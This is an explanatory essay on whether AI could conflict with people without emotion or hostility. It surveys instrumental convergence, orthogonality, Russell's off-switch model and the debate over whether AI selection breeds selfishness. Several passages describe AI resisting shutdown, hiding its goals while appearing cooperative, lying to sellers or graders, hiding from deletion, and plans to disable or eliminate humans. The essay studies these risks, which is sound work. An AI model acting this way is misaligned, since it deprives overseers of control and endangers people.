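# Can humans and advanced AI come into conflict without emotions or hostile intent?

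## What conflict, emotion, need and intent mean here

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether people could come into conflict with an AI system that has no emotions, needs or hostile intentions. Some think incompatible goals and limited resources are enough. Others reply that a machine without drives of its own has nothing to fight for, or that a clash of goals rarely has to end in violence. Still others point to institutions and markets, which can cause harm that nobody intends. The disagreement is partly about words, because "conflict" and "without intent" each have several meanings, and the answer for a given case depends on which meanings are used.

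Suppose an electricity company puts an AI system in charge of a regional power grid and gives it one task for the night, which is to keep a large computing centre running until a long calculation finishes. The grid can deliver 100 megawatts. The calculation needs 80, and the nearby town needs 40 to heat its houses. The system gives the computing centre its 80 megawatts, and half the town loses power. The case is hypothetical, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect AI agents to move into energy management in the near future (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). What would have to be true for this to be a conflict between the town and the system?

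### Four things people call conflict

In the broadest sense, conflict requires only a *clash of goals*, which exists when one party getting more of what it pursues leaves another with less of what it pursues or needs. The peace researcher Johan Galtung, in *Theories of conflict*, similarly defined conflict as actors in pursuit of incompatible goals. In his formal version, no outcome acceptable to the parties is possible. The grid example fits this definition because the task requires at least 80 megawatts and the town at least 40, so any division acceptable to both would take at least 120, and the grid has 100. The shortfall doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. A clash that follows in this way from what the parties pursue and what they share is a *structural conflict*. This assumes that the system pursues something, and some philosophers deny that a program literally has goals.

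Other researchers define conflict more narrowly. For Sandole, parties are in conflict only when they pursue incompatible goals by undermining each other's ability to reach them, so a town that merely sits in the dark is not yet in conflict. Bartos and Wehr also require the actors to act against each other. They treat hostility as a separate source of conflict that can operate alone or together with incompatible goals.

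Hammond and colleagues instead use "conflict" to mean *a failure to reach an outcome that would have been better for both*. They look at mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. There they count as conflict any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose the calculation, which needs 80 megawatts, could start at midnight, when the town needs only 20, and still finish on time. The 100 megawatts available would then cover both, so the evening blackout was avoidable and counts as conflict. If the calculation cannot wait, no schedule spares the town without hurting the task, and the same blackout falls outside the definition. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that others often use the word more narrowly. Their definition covers lawsuits, wars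 and the depletion of shared natural resources, but it does not consider how resources are divided, so a system that took everything and wasted nothing would not count as being in conflict with anyone.

*Violent conflict* is the use of force to settle a clash of goals, which is only one way a clash can end. The residents might complain to the regulator, buy generators, or drive to the substation and throw the switch by hand. None of that is violence until somebody stops them by force or they start smashing equipment. In the bargaining model of war, fighting is a failure to agree on a division that both sides prefer to fighting, so the clash alone does not explain the violence.

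People also use "conflict" to mean *one-sided harm*. To harm people is to set back their interests, and the cause of the harm does not need interests of its own. Lead in a water pipe has none, yet it can damage a child's brain. In the same way, the residents can lose warmth, income and refrigerated medicine to a system that has nothing at stake. Whether the system has needs of its own bears on whether it is a party to a two-sided conflict, but it can harm the residents either way.

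### Emotion and need

An emotion, in the ordinary sense, is a felt state, such as fear or anger, that also influences behaviour. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that influences behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not it is felt. Evidence about behaviour can therefore support the claim that a machine has functional emotions without helping to show whether it feels anything.

A *need* is something a being must have to survive or fare well. The residents need heat. The grid system can use electricity for its task and stops running without it, but showing that stopping is bad *for the system* would require a further argument. In everyday speech, people say a car needs petrol without implying that an empty tank harms the car's welfare. People arguing about AI can easily shift from this everyday sense of need to the one that implies welfare.

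Engineers already speak of conflict with machines that they don't believe have feelings or needs. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines human-AI conflict as a difference between the human operator and the automated system in what they observe, how they interpret it or what they do. His best-known example is the Boeing 737 Max, in which a faulty sensor activated a flight-control system that pushed the aircraft into a dive and prevented the pilot from pulling up. Wen's definition doesn't require a motive, and a broken sensor is enough to meet it, so it covers many cases that other writers would call malfunctions.

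### Four readings of "without intent"

When someone claims that an AI system could harm people "without intent", the claim can mean any of the following.

1. *No hostility.* The system does not aim at anyone's harm as an end in itself. It may still cut the town off deliberately, because it is after the power.
2. *No emotions or needs.* The system feels neither anger nor fear, and nothing goes well or badly for it. It can still plan, and it can still use harm as a means.
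3. *Harm foreseen but not aimed at.* The system's own forecast includes cold houses, but the cold houses are no part of why it acts.
4. *No goals or intentions at all.* The controller follows a fixed rule, or breaks down, and pursues nothing.

The list starts with the weakest claim, and each later reading removes more of the ordinary notion of intent. The readings do not nest perfectly, because a person with strong emotions can also cause harm that he foresees but does not aim at.

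Jeremy Bentham gave the classic statement of the distinction between foreseeing a result and aiming at it in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A result is *directly* intentional when the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional when the person thought it likely but the prospect of it did not help cause the act. Bentham then divided direct intention into two kinds. A person intends a result *ultimately* when the prospect of it would have been enough to motivate them even if nothing further followed, and *mediately* when it attracts them only because it leads to something else.

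Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, he killed the king with oblique intention. If he killed the king out of hatred, the intention was ultimate. If he felt no hatred but killed the king to plunder the body, the intention was direct but only mediate. Only the killing out of hatred matches *hostile intent*. A robber who kills without ill will meets the condition of "no hostility", so an AI system's lack of hatred rules out only one of Bentham's four cases. None of the four fits "no goals or intentions at all", because Tyrrel has a goal in each; a branch falling on the king would fit.

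*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns much the same distinction into a test that researchers can apply to machines. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

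The result for the grid is less clear. If another source were certain to supply the calculation with power, the system would have no reason to cut the town off, so it intended to supply the calculation. If the houses were going to be cold anyway, say because a storm had broken the windows, the system would still cut the town off, so the cold was a side effect. But if the town were certain to draw 20 megawatts less whatever the system did, the system would again have no reason to act. The drop in the town's supply was therefore a means, and the system intended it, although it did not intend the cold that follows within the hour. "It did not intend to hurt the town" is true only if hurting the town means making the houses cold and does not include cutting their power.

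English judges have in certain cases accepted oblique intention as sufficient for murder, where the defendant does not aim to kill but knows that death is virtually certain to result. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales, in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton thinks that algorithms are more likely to do what would be criminal in a person as a side effect than by aiming at it, because they focus on one outcome and lack common sense. He also notes that oblique intention is hard to apply to systems that learn by trial and error without explicitly predicting what their actions will cause, because they do not foresee the harm. *Side-effect harm* is therefore the wider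 term. It means harm that an agent causes without aiming at it, whether or not the agent foresees it.

### Goals, misalignment and the intentional stance

A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps with something else. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee. Acquiring beans, operating the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off are all steps towards getting the coffee, and by their test the robot intends every one of them. It resists being switched off without fearing it. However, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that staying in operation has instrumental value only under some objectives and constraints, and that others would favour accepting the interruption.

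*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want it to pursue. If the company wanted both the calculation finished and the town kept warm, but the system pursued only the calculation, the system was misaligned. If the company did not care about the town, the system did what its owner wanted, and the conflict is between the town and the company, which used the system as a tool. Hammond and colleagues point out more generally that aligning each AI agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge. People can also easily misjudge what a system pursues. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the criterion developers used in training, the instruction a user gives, and the objective that best describes what the system then does, which can all differ.

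The *intentional stance* is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. An engineer takes this stance by predicting that the grid system will cut line 7 because it "wants" 80 megawatts for the computing centre and "believes" that line 7 serves the town. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the idea as the claim that we can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as trying to optimise an objective. The prediction can succeed whether or not the system is conscious.

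### A flood and an opponent

An opponent, unlike a flood, adjusts when people defend themselves. A flood can ruin the same houses as an army. But if the residents raise the levee by a metre, next year's peak will still depend on rain and snowmelt, and the town will stay dry if the engineers chose the right height. An army would look for a low stretch of the wall, dig under it, or wait for the guards to leave.

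Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), contrasted two devils in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His Augustinian devil is disorder. People may need all their resources to understand it, but once they do, it does not change its ways to confuse them. His Manichaean devil is determined to win. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and switches policy at the first sign that someone has seen through it. Wiener thought a physicist faces the Augustinian kind and can have many bad days and still succeed, because nature does not take advantage of them. A chess player faces an alert adversary and can lose the game by one mistake.

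Wiener's Manichaean devil is malicious, but an opponent can adjust to people's defences without malice. Suppose the residents get an electrician to move their street from line 7 to line 8. A controller with a fixed rule, which cuts line 7 whenever the load passes 100 megawatts, will not cut off that street again. A controller that plans how to get 80 megawatts to the computing centre will be short of power and cut line 8 as well. If the residents fit a manual override, a planner with enough access might disable it. Neither controller is angry, but the planning one is much more dangerous to the town, because each defence lasts only until the controller finds a way round it, and the residents have to prepare for moves they have not thought of. The town's safety therefore depends more on whether the controller can adjust than on whether it has feelings.

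Some cases fall in between. A thermostat works against an open window by heating for longer, which is a simple form of what Wiener calls feedback, the control of a machine by its actual performance. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, the thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, since it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A thermostat on its own is not an agent either, but the thermostat and its designers together are, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reward, since the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen. The town therefore has to watch the company as well as the controller.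 If engineers retrain the controller after every missed deadline, successive versions may learn to get round the town's defences even though no single version adjusts to them.

Hostility still affects how a dispute can end. A controller seeking 80 megawatts leaves the town alone once it gets the power elsewhere, but another source of power would not satisfy someone who wanted the town to freeze. *Rethinking Conflict*, from TRANSCEND, the peace-research network Galtung founded, treats incompatible goals as the root of conflict and hostile attitudes as a result of them, though it grants that these attitudes can also become causes.

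### Three uses of "structural"

In "structural conflict", "structure" means the goals and the shared resources. If one goal requires 80 units of a grid's power and another requires 40, a grid that supplies 100 cannot meet both, regardless of who runs it or what their character is.

In political science, structural causes of war are features of the relations among states, such as a shift in their relative power or the lack of a higher authority that could enforce their promises. Political scientists contrast these with the temper or mistakes of particular leaders. Structural causes make war more likely, but they can be present for decades without a war breaking out.

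Finally, "structural" can describe harm that a social system produces without any one person inflicting it. This sense goes back to Galtung's idea of *structural violence*, from his 1969 article *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*. *Inequality, Culture, and Violence* explains that, in his terms, direct violence is committed by identifiable people, while structural violence may involve nobody who directly harms anybody else. In the passage quoted in the Open University's *Johan Galtung and structural violence*, he locates the violence in the structure itself, where it "shows up in unequal power and consequently as unequal life chances". *Structural Violence* defends the concept as a useful tool for peace research against a 2008 attack by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. In the grid example, where the cause lies matters more than whether "violence" is the right word for such harm. Suppose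 the market rules favour the highest bidder, a regulator has approved the computing centre's contract, and the town council has put off buying a backup supply. Each of them acted within the rules, and the AI system carried out the result. Another 20 megawatts would end the clash between the calculation and the town, since 120 covers both, but under those market rules the next bidder might buy the extra 20.

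## The view that goals and scarce resources are enough

Many writers who think an AI system could come into conflict with people without emotion or malice start with a machine that has a harmless task. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gave the robot a *utility function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and only winning games against good players raised the score. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that picks the highest-scoring plan will try to stop people from unplugging it. If it expects an engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the engineer. More computing power and money would help it win more games, and it could get them by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Omohundro thinks the robot is dangerous because its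 utility function does not lower the score for murder, and he does not suppose that it is angry with the engineer.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. They do it because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want. On this view, the chess robot resists being unplugged for the same kind of reason, and it doesn't need anything like hunger or fear to do so.

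### The argument in five steps

Omohundro, Bostrom and the writers who followed them differ in the details, but most of their reasoning fits the same outline.

1. *The system pursues a goal.* It chooses actions by what they are likely to lead to. What it means to pursue a goal is a conceptual question, but whether developers build systems that do so is an empirical one.
2. *Energy, matter and continued operation help with most goals.* It is close to a conceptual truth that a system cannot act once it has stopped running. How much an extra unit of energy would help is empirical, since it depends on the goal and the available technology.
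3. *People use the same resources or can switch the system off.* This is empirical.
4. *Nothing in the goal gives weight to people.* That such a goal is possible is a conceptual claim. That a particular system has one is an empirical claim.
5. *So some of the system's best plans cost people something.* This is an inference from the other four, and it needs one more condition: taking the resource or blocking the switch must cost the system less than it gains.

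The argument requires only that an AI choose actions according to whether they lead to some outcome. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which worked out where each move might lead and favoured moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate. In that sense it aimed at checkmate, although it did not desire checkmate as a person desires food. Karnofsky then imagines an assistant with a web browser and access to a bank account, whose user asks it for a great television at a great price. Lying to a seller could help with that task, just as giving up a pawn can help win a chess game, and the assistant could find this tactic without feeling malice.

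Bostrom gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the claim that the same resources help with most goals. He claims only that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter.

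Bostrom thinks we shouldn't assume that a very capable system would stop acquiring resources once it had enough, even if it cared only about what happens on its home planet. It could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that plan better uses of the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. If technology made those resources easy enough to collect, even a small benefit would justify collecting them.

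The argument also depends on people being in the machine's way, since a machine that mined an uninhabited asteroid would leave everyone as well off as before. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), one of the first researchers to write at length about the dangers of AI, gave the best-known statement of how people might be in the way. The AI neither hates people nor loves them, he wrote, but they are made of atoms that it can use for something else. In a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he argued that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for a machine that only makes paperclips, because it could have made paperclips from the same matter. In his reply, Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not automatically nice.

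In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares added another way people could be an obstacle to an AI. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the book's online supplement, points out that people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) can build a second. The first would then have to share the universe's resources with a rival, or might lose to it. A system facing this risk has a deadline it does not control, and they think this might force it to act before it is ready. So even a system that needs nothing people own, and that nobody is trying to switch off, could have a reason to restrict what people do.

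### Could a very intelligent system have such a goal?

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, so a machine's intelligence would not guarantee that it cares about people. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, which a system can apply to any goal. He imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Being more intelligent would make it better at counting sand but would give it no reason to prefer another project.

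Bostrom tries to make the thesis hold even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. A system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand those facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Some philosophers would call the man irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly, moving every painful appointment to a Tuesday. His planning is what matters for predicting what he will do.

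Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. It allows for a superintelligence that values human welfare as well as one that values only the decimals of pi. Bostrom thought the second would probably be easier to build, but the thesis doesn't show this, and developers who train systems on large amounts of human writing are not choosing a goal at random. The thesis therefore removes one reason to expect an intelligent system to give weight to human welfare, but leaves open whether any actual system does.

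In the same Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that training by trial and error can give a system goals its developers did not intend, even when they mean well. Suppose a person grades a system's answers and is mistaken about some of the topics. A system that always tells the truth loses marks on those topics, while one that works out what the grader believes and says it does not. If they do equally well on everything else, the grading favours the second system, although the grader wanted the first. Karnofsky assumes that developers take no specific measures against this, so his argument describes what would happen by default, and better grading would weaken it. It also shows only that a system may end up with a goal its developers did not choose, and a system with such a goal could still give some weight to people.

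AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* describes a robot called Peelie that cares only about peeling oranges and finds reasons to seize the building, then the country, to protect its supply. The article presents Peelie as an illustration and concedes that people are unlikely to build a machine that powerful with only one goal. A commenter asks what would happen if Peelie also had a secondary goal of not harming humans. The outcome depends more on how much weight, if any, a system's goals give to people than on how strange its main goal is.

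### Three systems and 100 units of energy

The risk of conflict depends heavily on the kind of goal an AI has. As an invented example, suppose 100 units of energy are available each day and people need 60 of them. The other 40 are spare, and anyone can buy them for very little.

The first system's goal is to make as many glass bottles as possible, and each unit of energy lets it make 10 more. It takes the 40 spare units at once. Whether it takes more depends on how hard people resist. Suppose they resist a little harder each time, so that taking the first unit from them uses effort that could have made 1 bottle, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. The system still gains from the ninth unit, which yields 10 bottles and takes 9 bottles' worth of effort. The tenth would bring no gain, so the system stops with 49 units and leaves people with 51, which is 9 fewer than they need. If people could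 guard their supply well enough that taking each unit required 12 bottles' worth of effort, the same system would stop at 40 and harm nobody. If they could hardly resist at all, and each unit required only 1 bottle's worth, it would take all 100.

The second system also makes bottles, but it has an order for 300 of them and needs exactly 30 units. The people need 60, which brings the total to 90, so there is no clash over energy however intelligent the system is, though one could arise if the supply fell below 90. The order for 300 bottles is a *satiable goal*, because a limited amount of resources is enough to meet it in full. The bottle-maker without a limit has an *open-ended goal*, because more resources always help it make more bottles.

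The third system has the same order for 300 bottles, but it tries to maximize its chance of completing it. With 30 units of energy, it has a 99% chance of success. Each extra 10 units, spent on spare machines and repeated counts, halves the remaining risk of failure. The 10 units that nobody else needs reduce that risk from 1% to 0.5%. After that, the system can only improve its chances by using energy that people need. Taking everything would reduce the risk to below 0.01%. Bostrom describes such a case in a footnote, where an agent that has to make 32 paperclips keeps checking that it has made them. It acquires more resources for these tests as long as it has nothing better to do and doesn't have to give up anything that matters to it.

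That last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose taking people's energy carried a 1% risk that they would shut the third system down before it finished. The system would leave their 60 units alone, because it would be risking one percentage point of its chance of success to gain at most half a point. The open-ended bottle-maker is harder to deter, since each unit is worth another 10 bottles to it however many it already has.

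For the bottle-maker, the rule for taking one more unit from people is short. It takes the unit when

*b* > *c* + *wh*

where *b* is the number of bottles the unit yields, *c* is what it costs the system to get, *h* is the harm to people, and *w* is the weight that the goal gives to that harm. The claim that the goal gives people no weight is the claim that *w* is zero. If the goal instead counted each unit lost to people as 3 lost bottles, the system would take six units from them rather than nine, and if it counted each as 10 it would take none. A small concern for people therefore reduces the harm without necessarily preventing it.

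Neither this rule nor the calculations for the other two systems include a term for feeling. A system could have feelings that changed *w*, as sympathy does in people, but the clash occurs without them. Hostile intent would make *w* negative, because harming people would then count as a gain. A hostile bottle-maker might take energy it could not use, which would make matters worse for people, but the shortage of 9 units arose with *w* at zero.

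This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "not malice, but indifference". Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, draws the same distinction and also argues that superintelligent systems without human emotions and needs would be far more dangerous than systems with them. That does not follow from the energy example, where the hostile system does more damage. His argument is stronger if he means that indifferent systems are more likely. A machine would wish to hurt people only if someone gave it that wish or it acquired one in training, whereas a developer who specifies only "make bottles" has already given it a goal that leaves people out.

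### The coffee robot and the off switch

The same reasoning applies even when nobody competes with the system for energy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example of a coffee-fetching robot much like the one Ward and colleagues describe. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he writes that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is turned off.

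Russell gave a more exact version in 2019, in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves from one situation to the next and collects rewards. The robot's only reward is 1 for fetching the coffee. A human has probability *p* of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though the robot has, in Russell's words, "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

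Russell is right about his model, but the advantage of pressing the button is only *p*, the chance that the human interferes. If that chance is one in a million, the robot gains a millionth of a coffee by getting rid of the human. Any larger disadvantage to pressing the button, such as a penalty in its reward for hurting someone, would change its choice. The model shows that a goal can give a machine a reason to disable a person without any feeling being involved, but it doesn't show that the reason is strong.

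Changing the goal can also remove the incentive to disable the off switch. Russell proposes a machine whose purpose is to realise human values but which is uncertain what they are. If a person reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the machine was probably about to do something the person would not want, so the machine benefits from having a working switch. This depends on people mostly pressing the switch for good reasons. Neither the original problem nor this proposed solution requires the machine to have feelings about people.

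Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors examine self-preservation in more detail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They say that the scenarios they fear do not come from explicit malicious intent. An AI could develop a goal of self-preservation because staying in operation helps it achieve almost any other goal. People could also give it this goal deliberately, because they want a more human-like companion or would be happy to see AI replace humanity. Either way, the system would have to avoid being switched off. To be more certain of this, it could end its dependence on people and then prevent them from disabling it in future, most surely by eliminating them.

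Such a system's first moves would depend on how powerful it is. While it is weaker than people, Bengio and colleagues expect it to hide its goals and appear cooperative. If it still needs human labour, it could pay people to do tasks, influence political leaders or hack into infrastructure. If it learns that a newer version is about to replace it, it may act early even if its odds are poor. It might also make a deal with people that benefits both sides, but Bengio and colleagues expect such a deal to last only until the system can take over.

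A system like this resembles the bottle-maker that wants to be surer of completing its order. It would try to overpower humanity only if it kept making sacrifices for smaller and smaller gains in its own safety. The attempt would itself put the system at risk, so a system that people were likely to leave running might be more likely to survive if it did nothing. The danger to people is greatest when the system expects them to switch it off soon, or when it has become powerful enough that the attempt carries little risk.

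The off-switch case also differs from the energy-supply case in what the system intends. The bottle-maker causes cold as a side effect, as in the power-grid example. The coffee robot deliberately disables the human to get the coffee, and would leave the human alone if there were no chance of them touching the switch.

### How strong is the incentive, and how common are the goals?

The five steps do not settle how large the incentive is. Bostrom's boldest conclusions, about a system that would expand through space indefinitely, concern a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can acquire resources with very little effort. He says that agents without such technology, or with competitors of similar power, may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. He adds that nobody yet fully understands how strategic considerations would change a superintelligence's reasons for acting if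 it is unsure whether it has rivals. In the energy example, the open-ended bottle-maker had the same goal each time but took 60, 9 or none of the people's units, depending on how much it would lose to resistance.

The steps also do not establish what proportion of AI systems would have such goals. "A wide range of final goals" is unquantified, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress the "almost" in "almost any goal", because a superintelligence that cares deeply about humans is possible. Eden notes that Omohundro's argument covers only systems that improve themselves and maximise a utility function, in particular circumstances such as a free market.

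Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about a great many strange things, perhaps millions. This would make it more likely to have an open-ended goal, and a system with 999 preferences that can be fully satisfied and one that can't would still use all the energy left over from the 999. But having more preferences would also make it more likely that at least one concerned people's welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that keeping people alive, happy and free would not be the best way to satisfy any of them. That is an empirical prediction about what training produces, and the argument from instrumental convergence cannot establish it, although later researchers have tried to calculate how often randomly chosen goals would favour seeking power.

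## The view that conflict needs drives of the machine's own

The argument from goals and scarce resources assumes that the machine pursues something, and some critics dispute that assumption. They argue that people fight over land, food and status because their ancestors had to compete for them. A computer has no such ancestors, so it would have nothing to fight for, however intelligent it became.

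The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun took this position in 2019. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) summarises their argument that natural selection gave humans their drive to dominate, and that there is no reason to expect the same drive in AI systems, which are not its products. On this view, an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy might threaten humanity, but one that people built would not. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker considers "superintelligence" an incoherent notion and thinks the discussion needs more cognitive science. An article in the magazine *Skeptic* takes up Michael Shermer's objection that the story of an AI catastrophe combines many separate claims and fails if any of them is false. A drive to dominate would be one more such claim, though the article does not rely on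 it.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop the objection in more detail in a paper. In a forum post also called *The selfish machine*, Boudry describes the paper as a somewhat competitive collaboration, because Friederich worries much more about AI than he does. Their conclusion is more cautious than LeCun's, since they think natural selection could make machines selfish under certain conditions.

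### Where selfish drives come from

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection already applies to AI. He used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires DNA. AI models differ, companies and customers keep some and drop others, and new models take over features of old ones. Hendrycks concluded that competition would favour AIs that look after themselves, as it usually favours organisms that do so in nature.

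Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. They deny that this is enough to make AI systems selfish, because the conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting.

Programs that evade deletion can become more common without fearing it, because they leave more copies. Suppose 1,000 programs run on rented servers, and 10 of them happen to contain code that hides them from the server owners. Each week the owners try to delete every program, but they remove only half of the ordinary ones and a tenth of the hidden ones. Each survivor then makes one copy of itself. The number of ordinary programs stays at 990, while the number of hidden ones grows by 80% a week. After ten weeks there are about 3,570 hidden programs, or 78% of the total.

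Now suppose a company controls the copying. Each week it tests the programs, throws out those it catches hiding, and copies the rest. If it catches half of the programs that hide each week, only about one program in 100,000 still hides after ten weeks. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, but hiding spreads only in the first.

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several ways. In the typical biological case, small random changes accumulate and each individual inherits its traits from a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once, and have some idea beforehand of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people decide which AI systems survive. They think Hendrycks defines natural selection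 broadly enough to include deliberate breeding, and then predicts results that we should expect only from *blind selection*, in which nobody chooses what survives.

### Why dogs are not wolves

Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles dog breeding more than it resembles life in the wild. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and say it has "gone feral" if it escapes that control. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient. A dog that attacks people often leaves no puppies, because its owners kill it or keep it from breeding. Developers likewise decided what to build after GPT-4, which did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

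They define a selfish AI as one whose unconditional goals include its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. Biologists mean something different when they call genes selfish. People's fondness for floppy ears explains why breeders keep producing cocker spaniels, so there is no need to say that the dogs' genes use floppy ears to manipulate people into breeding more of them. Similarly, spreading because customers like it does not make a chatbot selfish.

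Commercial competition might still push developers into building dangerous systems that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that two other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear power, became safer while companies competed. Passengers care about safety, regulators set standards, and a safety failure can cost an airline a lot of money. Pan Am's security lapses before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

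Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from nuclear reactors and aeroplanes. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI can go wrong in far more ways. Engineers also understand aeroplanes much better than they understand the inside of a neural network. But Boudry and Friederich point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some of these experiments went badly, and a few produced poisonous potatoes, but the farmers still chose which plants and animals to breed.

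The domestication analogy has a biological weak point. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (2025), Lord, Larson and colleagues object to the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control, because such species arose from a wider variety of interactions. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that most house cats choose their own mates. However, their argument does not need the word "domesticated", because it depends only on who controls the copying.

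A more serious limit, which Boudry and Friederich stress, is that control over copying does not guarantee safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal. People can also select for something by mistake, as Karnofsky's misinformed grader did. The grader did all the selecting, and the resulting system need not care about its own survival. It still does not pursue what the grader wanted, and that can be enough for their goals to clash. The domestication argument gives a reason not to expect selfish machines, but it doesn't show that a machine's goals will match ours.

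### Two senses of "goal"

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people fear AI partly because they use the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are drives that it can't bargain away. They persist in every situation and come with a sense of self and a deep urge for self-preservation. A computer's goals are narrow targets that apply only in a certain context and involve no self. A fox looks for food whether or not anyone has given it a task, while a chess program tries to checkmate its opponent only during a game and does nothing between games. Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who thinks even a superintelligent AI would sit there waiting for input.

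Boudry's two senses of "goal" each combine several properties that can occur separately. For example, a goal can last a long time without involving any sense of self. The grid controller from the first section keeps looking for 80 megawatts all night after a single instruction from the company in the evening. A commenter on Boudry's essay similarly wrote that chatbots have given way to agents that pursue goals for about an hour, and expected that period to keep growing. An AI's targets may be narrow and short-lived today, but developers can build AI with broader, longer-lasting ones.

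Boudry makes a related argument about deception. Some moths have wing patterns that mislead predators. The moth doesn't know it is misleading them, and its genes have no intentions. But the pattern affects how many copies of those genes reach the next generation, so Boudry thinks the genes have an interest in the outcome. He thinks deception always requires a deceiver that stands to gain at the expense of the deceived. In his view, a language model in use has no such stake, because nothing about its future copies depends on whether it fools the user. It can only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love.

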